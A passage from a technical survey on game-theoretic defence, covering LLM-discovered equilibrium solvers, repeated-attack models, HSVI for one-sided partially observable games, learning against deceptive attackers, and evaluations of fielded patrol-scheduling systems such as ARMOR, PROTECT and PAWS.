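Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used a language model to redesign solvers. Their system, AlphaEvolve, repeatedly prompts the model to change a solver's code, runs the new version on four small training games, and favours versions with lower exploitability. They started from CFR+ and tested the resulting solver on those four games and fourteen others.

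The best CFR variant had the lowest exploitability of all the methods compared on 15 of the 18 games. By removing parts one at a time, the researchers found three that mattered most:

- It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy.
- It discounts negative regrets more heavily than positive ones.
- It forecasts the next regret and raises the result to the power 1.5, which favours the leading actions.

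The paper's formula for discounting negative regrets keeps 44 per cent of a negative total at iteration 10 and 33 per cent at iteration 1,000, compared with 50 per cent at every iteration under the usual setting for discounted CFR. This is milder than the paper's description of the discounting as "extreme" and almost instantaneous.

The team then kept only these three parts. By their reported scores, the simplified solver was typically about 24 per cent less exploitable than the original on the new games but about six times more exploitable on the training games. Much of the discovered code was therefore overfitted to the training games. A similar search for PSRO produced a new meta-strategy solver, and simplifying it also improved results slightly on new games.

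These solvers have no proof of convergence, and the results come from a single run of the discovery process. The test games have fewer than 350,000 information sets, and many belong to the same families as the training games. The 500-iteration delay makes the CFR variant unsuitable when there is time for only a few hundred iterations. A defender can still use such a solver safely on a game small enough for an exact exploitability check, because the check doesn't depend on how the solver works.

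### Guarantees after approximation

An exact solver's guarantee usually weakens when a neural network replaces part of the calculation.

| Method | Guarantee with exact calculations | With learned approximations |
|---|---|---|
| Double oracle and PSRO | An equilibrium when no better response exists | Depends on training finding a better response whenever one exists |
| CFR | The average strategies approach an equilibrium | Persistent network errors can leave exploitability that more iterations won't remove |
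| Magnetic mirror descent | The latest strategies approach a slightly shifted equilibrium | No general guarantee for large networks |
| Safe re-solving | No more exploitable than the old strategy | The limit loosens as errors in the estimated values grow |
| Obscuro's search | None in general | None in general |

If a network used in CFR underestimates an action's regret at a single decision by δ in every round, the estimated average regret there can be zero when the true average is δ. Extra iterations reduce the ordinary CFR error but leave δ unchanged.

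### Matching the method to the defence

Double oracle is a good first choice when a defender has a manageable set of safeguards and a reliable way to find the best attack on any mix of them. It produces a short list of safeguards with a probability for each, which is easy to inspect and deploy. If finding attacks requires training, the anytime version of PSRO produces the same kind of list and considers the attacker's full range of options. For a general-sum problem, the defender can still use these methods to collect useful attacks, but should choose the final probabilities with the commitment or maximin calculations given earlier.

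A regularised policy-gradient method is better suited to a defence with many stages and observations, such as intrusion response, if a fast simulator is available. Rudolph and colleagues list Hammar and Stadler's work on intrusion response among the applications that might benefit from switching to such a method. Neural CFR is worth comparing with this method on a version of the problem small enough for the defender to measure exploitability exactly.

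Search during play makes sense only if the defender has time to run it before acting. Ataraxos took about 1.26 seconds per move on one high-end graphics processor. That could be acceptable for deciding whether to isolate a server, but it would be too slow and expensive for a filter that handles thousands of requests a second.

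## Defending against an attacker who learns from each attempt

An attacker who fails can usually try again, and may have learned something about the defence from the failure. Suppose the attacker in the original two-filter example gets two attempts, stops after the first success, and learns only whether each attempt worked. The outcome then depends on whether the defender draws a new filter for the second attempt.

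### Repeated attempts against two filters

If the defender redraws the filter from the 40-60 mix before each attempt, either attack has a 0.4 chance of succeeding every time. The attacker learns nothing useful from a failure because it doesn't affect the next draw. The chance of at least one success in two attempts is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

Now suppose the defender draws once and keeps the same filter for both attempts. Attack 1 fails 90 per cent of the time against filter 1 but only 40 per cent of the time against filter 2, so a failure is evidence that filter 1 is running. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's probability for filter 1 rises from 0.4 to

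(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.6

At this belief, attack 1 would succeed at a rate of 0.3 and attack 2 at a rate of 0.5, so the attacker switches to attack 2. The overall success rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

The defender can choose a better mix for a filter that persists. The attacker makes a second attempt only after a failure, so its plan is just a pair of attacks. If the defender draws filter 1 with probability p, the plans succeed at these rates:

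- Attack 1 twice: 0.84 − 0.65p
- One of each, in either order: 0.68 + 0.05p
- Attack 2 twice: 0.36 + 0.55p

The highest of the three success rates is lowest at p = 0.16/0.70, or about 0.23, where it is 69 per cent. Changing the mix therefore helps much less than redrawing the filter. No other way of choosing the two filters is better than fresh draws, even if the second choice depends on the first, because an attacker who picks between the attacks with equal probability each time has a 40 per cent chance of success against either filter, and so a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts.

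The same calculation for other numbers of attempts gives these success rates:

| Attempts | New draw each time | One draw, p = 0.4 | One draw, best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 (p = 0.40) |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.700 | 0.691 (p = 0.23) |
| 5 | 0.922 | 0.949 | 0.947 (p = 0.48) |

The best persistent mix falls and then rises as the number of attempts grows, so a defender can't find it by making a simple adjustment to the best mix for one attempt. Even if the defender makes a fresh draw before each attempt, an attacker with five free attempts succeeds 92 per cent of the time.

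A defender has to model the whole sequence of attempts, including what ends it. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 and the attacker can retry without limit or penalty, the attacker eventually succeeds. If the defender instead shuts the attacker out with probability d after each failure, the attacker's overall success rate S satisfies S = 0.4 + 0.6(1 − d)S, which gives about 0.57 when d = 0.5. Multi-turn prompt attacks, in which someone sends a language model several messages in one conversation, are also sequences of this kind.

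### Why a strategy for the whole game is safer

In a sequential game, an attacker's strategy is a rule that turns everything the attacker has done and seen so far into probabilities for its next move. Every method of learning is such a rule, whether the attacker updates beliefs by Bayes' rule or trains a neural network. The defender's maximin strategy x* for the whole game satisfies u(x*, y) ≤ v for every attacker strategy y. The defender therefore doesn't need to know how the attacker learns, provided the model includes the moves and observations that the attacker uses.

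A one-shot mix limits only the success rate of a single attempt. Repeating it with fresh draws works in the two-filter example because nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. It can fail if an attempt changes the situation. Suppose a failed attack 2 lets the attacker improve that attack, which raises its success rate by 0.2 against both filters on the second attempt. Suppose also that the defender can see which attack failed. Working backwards gives the defender's best strategy:

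1. After a failed attack 1, the table is unchanged and the second attempt is worth 0.4 to the attacker.
2. After a failed attack 2, that attack's success rates are 0.9 and 0.4. The defender should now run filter 1 with probability 0.2, and the second attempt is worth 0.5.
3. A first attempt with success rate u is therefore worth u + 0.4(1 − u) with attack 1 and u + 0.5(1 − u) with attack 2.

| First attempt | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
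|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Attack 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Solving this table gives p = 0.29 for the first draw and an overall success rate of 0.67. If the defender uses the 40-60 mix both times, an attacker who sends attack 2 twice succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76.

### One-sided partially observable games

Working backwards is easy in that example because the defender knows the situation after each attempt. A defender who is protecting a network often doesn't know which machines the attacker already controls. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study games in which one player has this kind of uncertainty and the other has none. In the security version, each stage has four steps:

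1. The attacker sees the current state, but the defender doesn't.
2. Both players choose an action at the same time.
3. The state changes, and the defender receives an observation that may give partial information about it.
4. The attacker sees the defender's action and observation.

The game has no fixed end, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The attacker is uncertain only about the defender's next action.

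Limiting the uncertainty to one side avoids nested beliefs. If both players lack information, each has to estimate the state, the other player's estimate of the state, and so on. In a one-sided game, the attacker can work out exactly what the defender believes, so a single probability distribution over states, b, is enough to summarise the past.

If the defender takes action a₁ and observes o, its new belief in state s′ is proportional to

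Σ over s and a₂ of b(s) π₂(a₂ | s) T(o, s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

Here π₂ is the attacker's strategy at this stage and T gives the transition and observation probabilities. As in the intrusion-response game, the update depends on the attacker's strategy, so a solver has to find both players' strategies together. It does this with an equation for V(b), the best total reward the defender can guarantee from belief b:

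V(b) = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of [expected reward now + γ × expected V(next belief)]

This is the backward calculation from the previous example, with beliefs in place of known situations.

V is convex. The attacker knows the state, so against any fixed defender strategy it can choose the reply that is worst for the defender in each state. The strategy's guarantee is then the average of its guarantees in each state, weighted by the belief b, so it is linear in b. V is the maximum of these linear functions at each belief, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

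The persistent two-filter game has the same structure, but here the attacker is the player who doesn't know the state. At each belief p, the game's value for two attempts is the highest of the three lines given earlier. The defender wants the attacker to start from the belief where this value is lowest, p = 0.23.

### Heuristic search value iteration

There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so a solver can't update V at all of them. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) concentrates on those that matter most from the starting position. HSVI was originally for problems with a single decision-maker. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017) extended it to these games in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*.

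HSVI keeps a lower and an upper bound on V. The lower bound is the highest of a set of linear functions, each of which some defender strategy can guarantee. It starts with a defender who picks actions uniformly at random. The upper bound starts from an easier game in which the defender can see the state. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Begin at the initial belief.
2. Solve the current stage with a linear program under each bound, and use the results to tighten both bounds at this belief.
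3. For each action and observation that could follow, find how far the gap between the bounds at the next belief exceeds a tolerance, and multiply that by the probability of getting there.
4. Move to the belief with the largest product, and repeat from step 2 until no gap exceeds the tolerance.
5. Return to the start, and stop once the gap at the initial belief is at most epsilon.

The last attempt of the persistent two-filter game shows how the bounds meet. An attacker who picks evenly between the attacks succeeds at a rate of 0.4 whatever the filter, so the lower bound is 0.4 everywhere. An attacker who could see the filter would succeed at a rate of 0.6 + 0.1p, so the upper bound at p = 0.4 is 0.64. Solving the stage at p = 0.4 gives the true value, 0.4, which lowers the upper bound there to meet the lower bound. The upper bound now runs in straight lines from 0.6 at p = 0 to 0.4 at p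 = 0.4 and 0.7 at p = 1, and it happens to equal the true value for every belief.

When HSVI finishes, its bounds give an approximate equilibrium with the chosen epsilon. If the defender stops it early, they still have a strategy that guarantees a payoff of at least the current lower bound, which is a firmer assurance than a trained best response can give.

The 2020 paper tested the algorithm on a single processor core. In one set of games, two pursuers search for an evader on a grid and receive 100 for catching it. Reaching a gap of 1 took 4.5 seconds on a grid with three columns and nearly three hours with seven. With eight columns, the game had 3,171 states and the gap was still 1.245 after ten hours. The paper reports solving games with up to 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions. A network of only 12 machines, each either compromised or clean, has 4,096 states. According to Horák and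 colleagues, a modified version for one cybersecurity problem describes beliefs more compactly and scales to larger games, but loses the theoretical guarantees.

The discount factor also needs care in security problems. With γ = 0.95, a breach at stage 20 counts only 38 per cent as much as one at stage 1. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* removes the discount and adds rewards until the game reaches a target state, which suits a defender who cares equally about early and late breaches.

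Other solvers relax the assumption that the attacker sees everything. In *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, Horák and Bosanský allow both players to have private information, as long as each can reconstruct the other's beliefs. Their algorithm finds close approximate solutions to games with hundreds of states. Delage and colleagues extended HSVI to the general two-sided case and proved that their solver reaches any chosen accuracy in finite time. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) and *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) also address the general case.

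### Threshold strategies for intrusion response

The intrusion-response game described earlier is one-sided, and the defender's threshold strategies allow a much simpler search. Hammar and Stadler prove that the attacker also has a threshold response if the defender becomes more likely to act as its belief that an intrusion is under way rises, and always acts when it is certain. The attacker starts an intrusion when the defender's probability of acting is low enough, and abandons it when that probability becomes too high. With seven defensive measures, a best response consists of seven thresholds for the defender or 14 for the attacker.

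The researchers tested the defender's theorem's condition on alert counts by fitting alert distributions to 23,000 time steps of measurements and checking about 72 million combinations of values. Almost all of the combinations met the condition, which makes threshold strategies a reasonable choice, but the theorem requires every combination to meet it.

A fixed threshold would be easy to exploit, because the attacker sees the alerts and can calculate the defender's belief. It could continue until just before the threshold and then withdraw. The defender therefore needs to randomise. The researchers' algorithm, Threshold Fictitious Self-Play, finds suitable probabilities in four steps:

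1. Hold the attacker's strategy fixed and train the defender's seven thresholds in simulation. Shift all of them slightly at random, compare the results of shifting in opposite directions, and move towards the better one.
2. Train the attacker's 14 thresholds against the defender's strategy in the same way.
3. Add each new set of thresholds to that player's collection, and let the player's strategy be an even mix over its whole collection.
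4. Repeat until trained best responses gain little.

During training, each threshold θ is slightly blurred so that small changes have a measurable effect. At belief b, the odds of acting are

[b(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − b))]²⁰

With θ = 0.5, the defender acts with probability 0.02 at a belief of 0.45, 0.5 at 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.55.

Each of the four training runs used a different random seed and took about five hours, and the results settled after roughly 100 iterations. The algorithm converged much faster than neural fictitious self-play, which doesn't use thresholds. On the same game, HSVI brought its own error measure below 5 within an hour. The two measures differ, so the experiment doesn't establish which method is better.

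The team compared the learned strategy with two fixed rules on the replica network. One rule takes a defensive measure after any alert, and the other does so once Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, has dropped 100 packets.

| Defence | Average intrusion length | Effect on clients |
|---|---|---|
| Learned strategy | 2 steps | Blocks slightly more traffic than the Snort rule |
| Snort rule | 3 steps | Blocks the least traffic |
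| Act on any alert | Close to 0 steps | Blocks the most traffic, usually before an intrusion starts |

Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the learned strategy shortened the average intrusion from about 90 seconds to 60. Both fixed rules did worse as the attacker adapted during training, while the learned strategy improved.

The solution also shows what the attacker wants the defender to believe. The defender's expected result is worst when it estimates the chance of an intrusion at about 25 per cent. It is then unsure, but not alarmed enough to use up its defensive measures before the attack begins.

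The learned strategy performed almost as well on the replica as in simulation. Because the simulation used statistics from the replica, this confirms that the model fits the replica but does not show that the strategy would work elsewhere. The team did not try it on a live network, for safety reasons.

### Learning the aims of a series of attackers

So far the defender has known the attacker's payoffs, or has assumed the worst. A defender who faces many attackers could instead learn from their behaviour which commitment works best. Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues studied this problem in 2015 as a repeated Stackelberg game. Each day the defender commits to a mixed strategy, then an attacker arrives and plays a best response. Each attacker is one of k known types, but the defender doesn't know in advance which types will come.

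Only a finite number of the infinitely many mixes need testing, as the earlier triple-harm game shows. Suppose some attackers value both attacks equally, while others value a success with attack 2 at 1.5 times a success with attack 1. The first type switches from attack 1 to attack 2 when p passes 0.4, and the second type switches at 0.24. Between these points nobody changes attack, so the defender's expected loss is linear in p and is lowest at one end. The useful candidates are therefore just under 0.24, where the defender loses 0.48 to either type, and just under 0.4, where it loses 0.4 to the first type and 1.2 to the second. The higher p is better only if fewer than one attacker in ten is of the second type.

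A defender who can identify each attacker's type afterwards can calculate what every candidate would have lost that day. A standard learning algorithm then shifts probability towards the candidates with the best records. According to *Learning in Auctions* (2015), Balcan and colleagues' method has an average regret of at most a constant times

√(n²k log(nk) / T)

after T days with n targets and payoffs between 0 and 1. Its running time isn't polynomial, because the list of candidates can be exponentially long.

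*Learning in Auctions* gives a different algorithm with a bound of 2√(k/T), where k is the number of types and T is the number of days. With two types, the bound is 0.09 after 1,000 days. The algorithm runs in polynomial time only if it has a tool that finds the best commitment against a known mixture of types, and the problem is NP-hard in general. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) studies attacks whose intensity changes over time.

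### Regret when the attacker reacts

These guarantees make sense when the sequence of attacker types doesn't depend on the defender's choices. If the same attacker returns and reacts to what the defender did before, low regret can be misleading. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identify the problem in the definition. Let fₜ be the defender's loss in round t, which may depend on all its choices x₁, …, xₜ so far. For a fixed alternative y, the two ways to measure regret are:

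- Ordinary regret: Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)
- Policy regret: Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret measures how much better the defender would have done with another defence, y, if the attacker had still reacted to the defender's original choices, which could never happen. Policy regret accounts for how the attacker would have reacted to y.

Suppose an attacker makes one attempt a day, with a 0.4 chance of success, and each success causes a loss of 1. The defender can investigate each day, which adds 0.1 to the day's loss. An investigation doesn't stop that day's attempt, but it keeps the attacker away the next day. A defender who never investigates loses an average of 0.4 a day. Ordinary regret compares this with investigating every day while the attacker keeps coming, which would lose 0.5 a day, so the defender appears to have made no mistake. But if the defender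 investigated every day, the attacker would stay away after the first day and the loss would fall to 0.1 a day, so the policy regret is 0.3 a day.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret guarantees low ordinary regret. In this example it doesn't, because a defender who investigates every day adds 0.1 of ordinary regret with each investigation, since the attacker isn't there. CFR can still rely on ordinary regret because it uses regret to compute average strategies in simulation, not to judge how a live defence has performed.

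No learning algorithm can keep policy regret low against every attacker. Arora and colleagues prove this using an attacker who remembers the defender's first choice forever. Any algorithm has some first choice y that it makes with positive probability p. If the defender starts with y, the attacker makes it lose 1 in every later round, and otherwise the defender loses nothing. Expected policy regret is therefore about pT over T rounds. Ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round the defender's current choice doesn't affect its loss.

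Learning is possible if the attacker remembers only the last m rounds. The defender makes a choice, keeps it for a batch of τ rounds, and gives the learning algorithm only the average loss over the batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the attacker remembers nothing but the current choice, so the remaining losses show how that choice performs in the long run. If the original algorithm has ordinary regret of at most R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret is at most

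τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the loss due to learning from fewer, longer rounds. The second covers the start of each batch, when the attacker still remembers the previous choice, and the third covers an unfinished batch at the end.

For EXP3, a standard algorithm that learns only from the results of its own choices, the total grows as T^(2/3). With two options and m = 1, the bound is about 0.20 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.04 after a million. Arora and colleagues did not determine whether the batches are necessary or how much their bounds could be improved.

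Batches can undermine a randomised defence if the defender's options are filter 1 and filter 2. The defender then keeps one filter for a whole batch, so the attacker can learn which it is, as happened with the persistent draw in the two-filter example. Comparing the defence with the best fixed filter is also too weak a test, because that filter concedes 0.6 to an attacker who has identified it. The defender can avoid both problems by treating each mix (p = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on) as one option and drawing a new filter from the current mix in every round of the batch.

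### Attackers who feign preferences

A defender who learns an attacker's aims from its behaviour gives the attacker a reason to mislead the defender. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies attackers who copy the behaviour of another type of attacker. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) criticises earlier learning algorithms for assuming that attackers are truthful.

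In the triple-harm game, an attacker who values both attacks equally would reveal this by switching attacks at p = 0.4. The defender would then commit to p just under 0.4, and the attacker would use attack 1, with a success rate of about 0.4. Suppose the attacker instead acts as if a success with attack 2 were worth three times as much, by choosing attack 2 whenever the defender uses filter 1 at all. The defender concludes that the two sides' interests are exactly opposed and always runs filter 2. The attacker then uses attack 1, with a success rate of 0.6. This choice is consistent with the false preferences, because an attacker who really had them would be indifferent between the two attacks against this defence.

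*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that the attacker's gain from such a pretence can be arbitrarily large. The defender's loss is limited, however, if the attacker keeps up the pretence and the defender plays its best commitment against the preferences it has inferred. The defender can always commit to the maximin mix, so the deception can at most remove the benefit of commitment and leave the defender with the maximin loss, which is 0.6 here.

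An attacker who later drops the pretence can do more damage. Suppose it values a success with attack 2 at 1.5 times a success with attack 1, but pretends to value them equally until the defender commits to p just under 0.4. If it then switched to attack 2, the defender would lose about 1.2 per attempt until it noticed the switch. The maximin mix would have kept the loss to 0.6.

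## Randomised patrols and inspections in use

Security forces have used game solvers to randomise patrols and inspections since 2007. Their experience shows that people can follow solver-made schedules day after day, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the schedules prevent attacks.

### The coverage model

Patrol planners use the security games described earlier, in which the defender commits to a mix of schedules and the attacker then picks a target. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, give each target four payoffs: one for each player if a patrol covers the target, and one for each if not. If a patrol covers target t with probability c, each player's expected payoff from an attack there is

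c × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (payoff if uncovered)

The model assumes that the payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is covered. If an attack on terminal 1 succeeds, the damage is the same whether the patrol was at terminal 2 or terminal 3. This makes the game much smaller. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose which 10 of 100 flights get an air marshal, but the defender needs only 100 coverage probabilities, one for each flight.

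Real schedules must be able to produce the chosen coverage probabilities. *Deploying PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with four map squares and a base camp in one of them. Every route starts at the camp and covers one other square, so the camp's square gets at least as much coverage as the other three combined, and no mix of routes can cover all four equally.

### Two targets and one patrol

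The payoffs for target 1 below come from Jain and colleagues, and those for target 2 are invented.

| | Target 1 covered | Target 1 uncovered | Target 2 covered | Target 2 uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 | 5 | −5 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 | −5 | 5 |

If the only patrol is at target 1 with probability c and otherwise at target 2, the expected payoffs are:

- Attack on target 1: 30 − 40c for the attacker and 25c − 20 for the defender
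- Attack on target 2: 10c − 5 for the attacker and 5 − 10c for the defender

The attacker prefers target 1 when c is below 0.7 and target 2 when it is above. The defender does best by committing to a c just above 0.7, where the attacker chooses target 2 and the defender gets about −2. Splitting the patrol evenly would draw the attack to target 1 and give the defender −7.5. Always guarding target 1 would give the defender −5.

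### Four systems

Milind Tambe and his collaborators, then at the University of Southern California, built four systems on this model and wrote most of the published evaluations.

| System | User | What it randomises | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police, from August 2007 | Checkpoints on roads into the airport, and dog patrols in its terminals | DOBSS, then ERASER-C |
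| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service, in a pilot from October 2009 | Which flights carry air marshals | ERASER-C |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard, in Boston from April 2011 | Routes, activities and start times of harbour patrols | PASAQ |
| PAWS | Conservation groups in Malaysia, from November 2014 | Routes of foot patrols against poachers | ARROW combined with BLADE |

### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

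Before ARMOR, the airport police rotated their checkpoints with some random changes. Jain and colleagues found that the old schedules never used the same checkpoint on two consecutive days, so an attacker could have learned which road would be clear.

The police also faced several kinds of attacker, from amateurs to well-financed terrorists, and didn't know which would come. ARMOR's first solver, DOBSS, gives each type its own payoff table and a probability. It then solves one optimisation problem to choose the police's mix and a best response for each type. An older method merges the types into one attacker with a separate plan for every combination of the types' choices. With eight terminals and four types, that makes 8⁴ = 4,096 plans, compared with 32 columns across DOBSS's four tables. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes tests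 in which DOBSS solved the dog-patrol game with four types within 80 seconds, while the older method couldn't handle more than two types in 20 minutes.

In simulations with the airport's payoff figures, three dog teams on an optimised schedule gave the police an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability gave −1.47. The solver maximises this payoff, so the optimised schedule was bound to do better with equal numbers of teams. The more useful result is that, in this model, optimising the schedule raised the payoff more than doubling the number of teams would have, though this depends on the payoff figures being right.

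In the field data, checkpoints detected 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in the whole of 2008, more than nine times the monthly rate. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the number of checkpoints changed and they couldn't control for other factors. Drug offences are also a poor proxy for terrorism. Someone carrying drugs may not have studied the checkpoints, so extra inspections could produce the same increase even if randomising had no benefit.

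### IRIS for air marshals

Air marshals can't take two flights that overlap, and each tour must return to its starting city. ERASER-C builds these constraints into the calculation.

Entering the payoffs was also difficult. A test with 2,571 flights needed four payoffs per flight, or 10,284 numbers. The team instead asked officials to score features of flights and calculated the payoffs from those scores, which reduced the number of entries to 114. However, one badly chosen score can affect the payoffs of many flights.

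In the largest simulation, a schedule that treated all flights equally achieved 81 per cent of the optimised schedule's payoff. The flights were real, but the payoffs and the numbers of marshals were hypothetical. The Air Marshal Service did its own evaluation before starting the pilot but did not release the results, so there is no public before-and-after comparison for IRIS.

### Why human attackers do not best-respond

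A best-responding attacker never picks the second-best target, even if it is almost as good as the best. People are less consistent. They may misjudge how often patrols visit a target, or see too little difference between two options to choose reliably. In the quantal-response model, people make mistakes more often when the mistakes cost them less. If target i is worth Gᵢ to the attacker, the probability of an attack there is

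qᵢ = exp(λGᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λGⱼ)

The attacker chooses at random when λ is 0 and approaches a best response as λ grows. λ depends on the units of the payoffs, so a value from one game can't simply be reused in another.

This table returns to the two-target example and gives the defender's expected payoff against a best-responding attacker and a noisy one.

| Probability that the patrol is at target 1 | Best-responding attacker | Noisy attacker, λ = 0.1 |
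|---|---|---|
| 0.5, an even split | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| Just above 0.7, the best commitment | −2.0 | −2.25 |
| 0.714, the maximin strategy | −2.14 | −2.14 |
| 0.8, about the best against the noisy attacker | −3.0 | −1.87 |

At 0.8, target 2 is clearly better for the attacker, but the noisy attacker still chooses target 1 about 38 per cent of the time. The defender breaks even on those attacks and loses 3 on the others, so it benefits from the attacker's mistakes. But if the attacker is fully rational, the defender does worse than it would with the maximin strategy.

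PAWS uses a variant called subjective utility quantal response (SUQR). It replaces λGᵢ with

w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

where the defender estimates the three weights from data. Expected payoff combines coverage, reward and penalty in a fixed way, whereas SUQR allows for attackers who care too much about one of them.

Laboratory experiments support these models. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) reports that a 2011 study by Rong Yang and colleagues found that quantal response outperformed competing models of how people behave in security games. Fang and colleagues report that SUQR did best in later experiments with human subjects. ARMOR's schedules, which assume a rational attacker, also did very well against human players in a 2009 study. However, Jain and colleagues say that the players' responses had predictable patterns that a new method might exploit. Laboratory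 volunteers may not behave like terrorists or poachers, who have more at stake and more time to plan.

### PROTECT in Boston harbour

As far as its developers knew, PROTECT was the first fielded security system to use quantal response. They treated the game as zero-sum, mainly because separate payoffs for the attacker would have required more information. Earlier systems had allowed for an attacker who might welcome publicity even from a failed attack.

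The number of possible patrols grew quickly with patrol length, so the team merged patrols that visited the same areas with the same main activities and dropped any that were never better than some other patrol. For 90-minute patrols, this reduced memory use from 540 to 20 megabytes.

Coast Guard experts could suggest only a broad range for λ. The team settled on 0.5 to 4 and chose 1.5, which gave the best average result across that range. With λ = 1.5, an attacker is about 4.5 times as likely to choose a target as one worth one unit less. The ratio is about 1.6 at λ = 0.5 and 55 at λ = 4.

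In simulation, the quantal-response strategy gave the defender a higher payoff than the maximin strategy throughout the range. It also did better against every attacker tested when the researchers made actual coverage differ from the plan by up to 0.1 or 0.2. The maximin strategy typically has several targets tied as worst for the defender, so a shortfall in coverage at any of them lowers its worst-case payoff, while the quantal-response strategy usually has only one such target. These results show that the quantal-response strategy tolerates a wrong value of λ, but not that real attackers follow the quantal-response formula, as every simulated attacker did.

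The Coast Guard's patrol records provide more direct evidence about predictability. Before PROTECT, patrols were scarce on one day of the week and peaked on another. On some days, some high-value areas got less attention than lower-value ones. Afterwards, the weekly lull disappeared and high-value areas got consistently more visits. The Coast Guard had also redrawn the patrol areas, so the before and after figures aren't exactly comparable, but the change in the weekly pattern is clear.

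A Coast Guard team that assessed the port from a terrorist's point of view judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported illicit activity for the first time on record, without any increase in patrol resources. However, the same team had given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, so these results can't all be credited to PROTECT. Boston may also have been an easy case, since Defense Media Network reports that the Coast Guard chose it partly for its relatively simple geography. New York adopted the system in early 2012, and The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports a later extension to Los Angeles and Long Beach.

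Users sometimes mistook chance for a fault. One asked why no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. If each day's patrol is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, the probability that a particular hour never comes up in 60 days is (23/24)⁶⁰, or about 8 per cent. On average, about two of the 24 hours will be missing, as the user had noticed.

### PAWS against poaching

The first version of PAWS ignored terrain. During a three-day test in Uganda in 2014, it recommended a route across a body of water, which rangers had to walk around. The team then built a map of routes along ridges, streams and other paths that animals, poachers and rangers all use.

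This still left about a trillion possible routes, so the solver works in stages:

1. ARROW chooses coverage probabilities that limit the defender's regret if the estimated animal numbers are wrong. It uses SUQR to predict where poachers will set snares.
2. BLADE tries to find a mix of routes that produces those probabilities.
3. If no mix can, BLADE adds a constraint that rules them out, and ARROW tries again.

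Fang and colleagues compared the resulting patrols in Malaysia with earlier ones that had surveyed tigers.

| | PAWS patrols | Earlier tiger surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 130 km | 625 km |
| Signs of human activity per km | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Signs of animals per km | 0.41 | 0.18 |

They acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison, because the patrols had different aims. The new routes also followed ridges that people and animals were already known to use. A fixed patrol along the same ridges might have found just as much, so the figures don't show how much of the difference came from randomising.

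Later field tests focused on predicting where poachers would strike. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, note that an earlier month-long trial in Uganda was inconclusive because it had no control group. They tested PAWS in parks in Uganda and Cambodia by comparing areas with high, medium and low predicted risk, and concluded that its predictions carried over well to new parks. In Cambodia, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares in a month. Comparing risk groups is a stronger design than comparing patrols before and after a change, but it tests the predictions rather than the randomised schedule.

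### Measuring protection when attacks are rare

Terrorist attacks are so rare that even a large benefit from a new patrol schedule would be hard to detect. If an airport suffered an attack every ten years on average under its old schedule and every twenty under a new one, the chance of five years without an attack would be 61 per cent under the old schedule and 78 per cent under the new one. Five years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence about which schedule was better.

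Jain and colleagues considered comparing old and new schedules by alternating between them for six months to a year, but decided against it. For a fair comparison, traveller numbers, political conditions and the attackers would have to stay the same. Attackers also respond to what they have observed over time, so they would behave differently under frequent schedule changes than under a permanent deployment. The team instead combined arrest records, expert opinion and simulations, and argued that perhaps the strongest evidence for the systems was the security forces' continued use of them.

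Continued use shows that the schedules were practical, and the police valued the time saved. But the police couldn't observe attacks that never happened, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of deterrence.

Predictability is easier to measure because no attacks need to occur. In one of the team's simulations, an attacker watched up to 100 days of checkpoints and looked for repeated sequences. The optimised schedule gave the police a better average payoff than a fixed rotation or a random schedule that never repeated a checkpoint on consecutive days. A security force could run the same kind of test on its real schedules.

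Poaching is common enough to measure directly, but rangers can count only the snares they find. Better patrols may find more snares at first and fewer later if poachers give up, so a rise or fall in the count can mean either success or failure. A fairer trial would randomly assign similar areas to optimised or conventional patrols, keep patrol effort equal, and use separate searches to estimate how many snares each kind of patrol missed.

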